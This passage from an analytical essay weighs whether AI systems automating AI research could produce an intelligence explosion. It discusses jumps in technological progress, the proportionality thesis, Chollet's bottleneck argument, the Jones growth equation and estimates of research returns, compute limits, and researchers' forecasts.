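Ten events produced a large jump that the researchers considered robust, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain ones. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends where they expected to find jumps. So jumps are unusual, but not rare enough to dismiss the possibility of one in AI. Hanson's assumption of smooth progress is reasonable only as a default.

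A jump in performance also need not mean that progress got easier. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship, largely because its builders spent a huge amount on it. Nuclear weapons are a better example of a new insight, since they released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak. Bostrom's equation is about gains per unit of effort, so cost matters more here than record performance.

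### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts also measured how long AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best players or experts. It took about 49 years in chess and more than 30 in Go. Image classification programs spent well over a decade below the level of an untrained person, then took only about three years to get from that level to a trained person's.

The chess and Go figures show a wide human range, which is evidence against applying the "village idiot to Einstein" claim to single skills. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom were talking about general intelligence, and a program that only plays chess can't use its gains to improve itself.

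More recent tests cover a broader range of skills, and AI has improved very quickly on some of them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

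This took eight months, compared with decades for chess. But the designers chose puzzles that people could do and models couldn't, so the models were bound to start near zero. A single average score also doesn't separate weak human players from strong ones, so it can't be used to measure how quickly AI went from the weak players' level to the strong players'.

Even if AI crossed the whole human range quickly, that wouldn't show that recalcitrance had fallen. Suppose developers spend $1 million a month and gain one point a month on some test, then later spend $20 million a month and gain ten points. Progress is now ten times faster, but each point costs $2 million instead of $1 million, so recalcitrance has doubled.

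Effort has been rising fast. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate it would have grown by a factor of about 2.2 between March and November 2026. We don't know how much of this went into the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests, so we can't work out recalcitrance from the scores. The slow cases have the same problem. Computers became vastly faster during the decades that chess programs took to overtake people, so we can't assume that effort was steady over the 49 years of progress.

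### Do smarter designers keep making smarter designs?

Some critics go further and expect improvement to keep getting harder. They reject what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, a premise his argument needs in a 2010 paper on the singularity. The thesis holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true and people can build a machine somewhat smarter than themselves, that machine can build one smarter by a similar proportion, and so on.

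For example, suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer. After 25 generations, the latest is nearly 11 times as intelligent as the people who built the first, and after 50 it is 117 times as intelligent. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never gets much above 21%. Every machine improves on the last in both cases, so Chalmers also needs the gains to hold up over many generations.

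In support, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. This is a good reason to think that a little more intelligence can sometimes matter a lot, but it doesn't show that the advantage stays proportionate through fifty generations. Turing also worked when computer science had hardly begun, and equally able people who came later had to look for ideas that he and others hadn't found.

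David Thorstad, also a philosopher, challenges the premise in a similar way. He argues that growth rarely stays exponential for long, and that a claim of very many doublings needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. He takes economists' data on research productivity as evidence that ideas get harder to find. He also expects bottlenecks, because a system can improve only as fast as its slowest essential part allows.

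Thorstad's other evidence is that computing power has grown exponentially while performance in areas such as chess has risen roughly in a straight line. But the shape of that line depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred. A steady rise in ratings looks like diminishing returns to computing power, but it means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he asks for evidence that the gains will last. Chalmers has very little, and a few impressive generations of AI wouldn't be enough.

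### Chollet on environment and bottlenecks

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wrote an essay in 2017 against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In the interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he objects that the idea relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. According to Summify, a site that condenses videos, he holds that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment acting together. On this view, improving only the brain would soon run into limits set by the body and environment.

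Chollet's main example is science, which already improves itself. Scientists invent instruments, computers and methods that help the next scientists, yet he thinks significant results arrive at a roughly constant rate while the resources devoted to science grow exponentially. Each advance removes one bottleneck and exposes another. The significance of a discovery is hard to measure, so the constant rate is partly a matter of judgement. But the example illustrates rising recalcitrance well, and it shows that a system can improve itself for centuries without explosive progress.

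It doesn't settle what would happen if AI made research effort grow much faster than the resources for science have grown. Chollet's bottlenecks would then matter most where extra thinking can't replace a slow step, such as running a long experiment or building a chip factory.

Chollet's current work is compatible with his earlier argument. According to another Summify summary, his lab Ndea wants to build a system that keeps improving itself without human involvement. Chollet never denied that systems can improve themselves, only that doing so leads to an explosion. He is still sceptical about adding ever more computing power. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he says that just making models larger has run its course and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems. Models have since become much better at the kind of adaptation ARC-AGI-3 tests,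 so any limit on scaling has not stopped progress there.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh adds that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it, so a very intelligent machine might still be poor at improving itself. The futurist Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

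## Measured returns to AI research and what they imply

Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from fields outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed many more researchers over time to keep improving at the same rate. Recalcitrance was rising because each researcher produced less progress, but progress continued because the number of researchers kept growing.

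AI could make the research workforce grow much faster, and an equation from growth economics shows how fast it would have to grow.

### The Jones equation and its threshold

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up progress by only about 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A constant staff improves efficiency by the same percentage every year if β is 0, but by only the same fixed amount every year if β is 1.

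Now let AI supply all the labour, as the philosopher Ord does in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is therefore the amount of computing, C, times efficiency, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If computing stays fixed, this rate rises as efficiency improves only if λ > β. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research effort. In these terms, Bostrom's question is whether AI adds effort faster than improvements get harder to find.

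In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) calculate how fast efficiency would grow at different values of r, assuming that AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work and that the first doubling takes a month. With r at 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still grows about thirtyfold in the first year. So if r is below 1, progress eventually slows, but it could be very fast at first.

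### Estimating r

If efficiency grows steadily, r is its logarithmic growth rate divided by that of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures for both. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year and effort grows 2.5-fold, r is ln 3.5 divided by ln 2.5, or about 1.4. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year and effort grows 3.3-fold, r is about 0.9.

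All four figures are reasonable. The 3.5 covers all kinds of software progress, while the 3 covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Staff at the leading labs has grown by a factor of two to three a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. Another estimate of software progress is tenfold a year, which would give an r of about 1.9 even with the faster growth in effort. Nobody outside the labs knows how they divide their research spending between staff and computing, so it is hard to tell which figure for effort is right.

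Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r for several kinds of software and compares them with Bloom's figure for the whole US economy. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. The table gives central estimates from these sources.

| Field | What improves | r |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | Overall productivity | 0.32 |
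| Computer chess | Computing needed to play at a given strength | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Efficiency of the solver | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Computing needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Logic solvers (Boolean satisfiability) | Efficiency of the solver | 3.5 |
| Language models | Computing needed for training | 1.9 |

Most of the software estimates are above 1, but the data behind them are weak. For chess, Epoch AI used Stockfish, an open-source program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it helps. For the other fields, it had only an average rate of improvement over several years, so each estimate rests on a single data point. It measured effort by counting the people who had published relevant papers. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4.

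Epoch AI gives most weight to chess because it has the best data. Eth and Davidson give it less because the chess program Epoch AI studied didn't rely on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Both have a point, so we have good data only on a less relevant field. Most of the AI estimates also measure the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the computing power needed to run each one. In image recognition, at least, the two fell at nearly the same rate.

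Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is roughly 1 to 4. A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It starts from the 1.4 for image recognition and doubles it, because more efficient training also produces smarter models. It then raises the figure to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It lowers this to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines on which to find new easy improvements. The last step, to 1.2, assumes that returns will worsen by 2030. Each adjustment is defensible, but each is also larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold.

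In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply after full automation. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

### Could a shortage of computing stop it?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million researchers with excellent ideas might not have enough of it.

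Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, more research labor can make up for scarce computing. If it is below 1, scarce computing eventually holds back progress however many researchers there are, unless ideas are getting easier to find.

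Counting all research computing gave an estimate of 2.58, while counting how many experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, while the cost of a single experiment at the largest scale rose faster than salaries.

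With only 27 observations, neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed every lab always used a third as much for research as for training. They concede that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for the −0.10 result.

Even the middle case, an elasticity of exactly 1, makes an explosion much harder, because the relevant return is then r multiplied by labour's share of research spending. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would reduce an r of 1.9 to 0.63.

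Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. This argument holds if small experiments remain informative. But if researchers have to test ideas at nearly the scale of the largest models, and labs keep using all their computing to train those models, the number of useful experiments doesn't rise. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but consider the evidence mixed.

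New algorithms may also need larger machines to help much. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that pretraining became 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If this pattern continues, better algorithms will bring smaller and smaller gains on a fixed stock of hardware.

### Two calibrations from late 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the whole feedback loop. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. On past trends, making algorithms about 2.7 times more efficient adds 6.5 points. If each point makes AI research about 15% more productive, 6.5 points multiply research effort by roughly 2.7. If r is 1, this is just enough to produce the same efficiency gain again, so about 15% per point is the threshold for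 the loop to sustain itself.

They put the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to about 9% per point.

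Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% per point. The loop would then be roughly three to seven times too weak, which is close to Naam's estimate.

But the threshold also depends on r. If r is 1.9 instead of 1, it falls to about 8%, and 9% would already be enough. There is also a rising trend that the average doesn't show. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. The loop was therefore probably still too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, but it is getting stronger.

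An acceleration could also be short. If a piece of code already runs at half the speed the hardware allows, AI can at most double its speed. Progress would then depend on parts of the work that AI hasn't sped up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research as a single quantity of labour, because this would imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace one of the world's best AI researchers. Tadepalli's model separates how many research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it only learns to do more tasks, the same computers must be divided among more work. An explosion requires each kind of return to be above 1, however high the other is.

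The efficiency return uses the same ratio as before. Efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by a factor of about 2.4, which gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli estimates the capability return using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Based on how task lengths vary in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli then counts only the part of this growth that came from better software, which gives a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

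Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations where it grew most slowly, compared with 85% in the fifth where it grew fastest. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could only make an explosion less likely.

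### How short can a cycle get?

In the Jones equation, any r above 1 sends efficiency to infinity at a finite date, a vertical asymptote on a graph. Bostrom's falling recalcitrance curve gave the same result at 18 months. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, but Ord argues that even approaching it is much harder than these equations imply, because they treat improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI has to design, train and start using its successor before the successor can contribute, and the training run alone can take three months or more.

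If this cycle never takes less than three months, there are at most four cycles in a year. Each brings a finite gain, so capability can't become infinite by any date. It can still grow extremely fast. A system that starts with a score of 2 and squares it every three months reaches 65,536 within a year.

A vertical asymptote requires the cycle time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total length of all the cycles is finite. If the first cycle takes a year and each one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, so there is no asymptote. When the cycles do shrink fast enough, even a fixed gain per cycle produces an asymptote.

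Ord thinks cycle times will probably reach a minimum. Growth would speed up as AI replaced slow human work, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off. This is a strong argument against the most extreme forecasts, but it still allows several years' worth of progress in a single year. It also means that monthly growth rates rising from 10% to 20% to 30% don't show that an asymptote is coming.

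### What AI researchers can and can't yet do

Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none that are longer. But AI's abilities also depend on the kind of task. Cunningham and colleagues summarise tests that developers published with their models, in which AI generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but solved few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that AI has found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety research problem, but that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

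Judging research ideas may be harder to automate than carrying them out. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen of them distinguished between coming up with ideas and executing them, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. One PhD student pointed out that even people with decades of experience find this difficult.

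Other evidence on judgement is more favourable. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Chan and colleagues write that AI can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. Even imperfect judgement could speed up work on algorithmic efficiency, where a program can measure whether a change helped. It would help less with research whose value takes years to become clear.

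### What researchers and lab leaders expect

Expert opinion is as divided as the estimates. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading labs, and 11 of the 25 named computing as a possible limit. The interviewees came from 182 people invited, so the sample isn't representative. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* forecasts faster progress than most. Forethought gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that forecast's median, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. Lab leaders tend to expect high returns to intelligence. Whitfill and Wu quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a temporary lead could become a lasting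 one because AI will help to build smarter AI. Chan and colleagues' paper, which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote, calls the evidence for an explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed. Bengio had earlier suggested that AI might hit a wall of growing complexity. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, but even a system that can do this would speed up progress only briefly if r is below 1.
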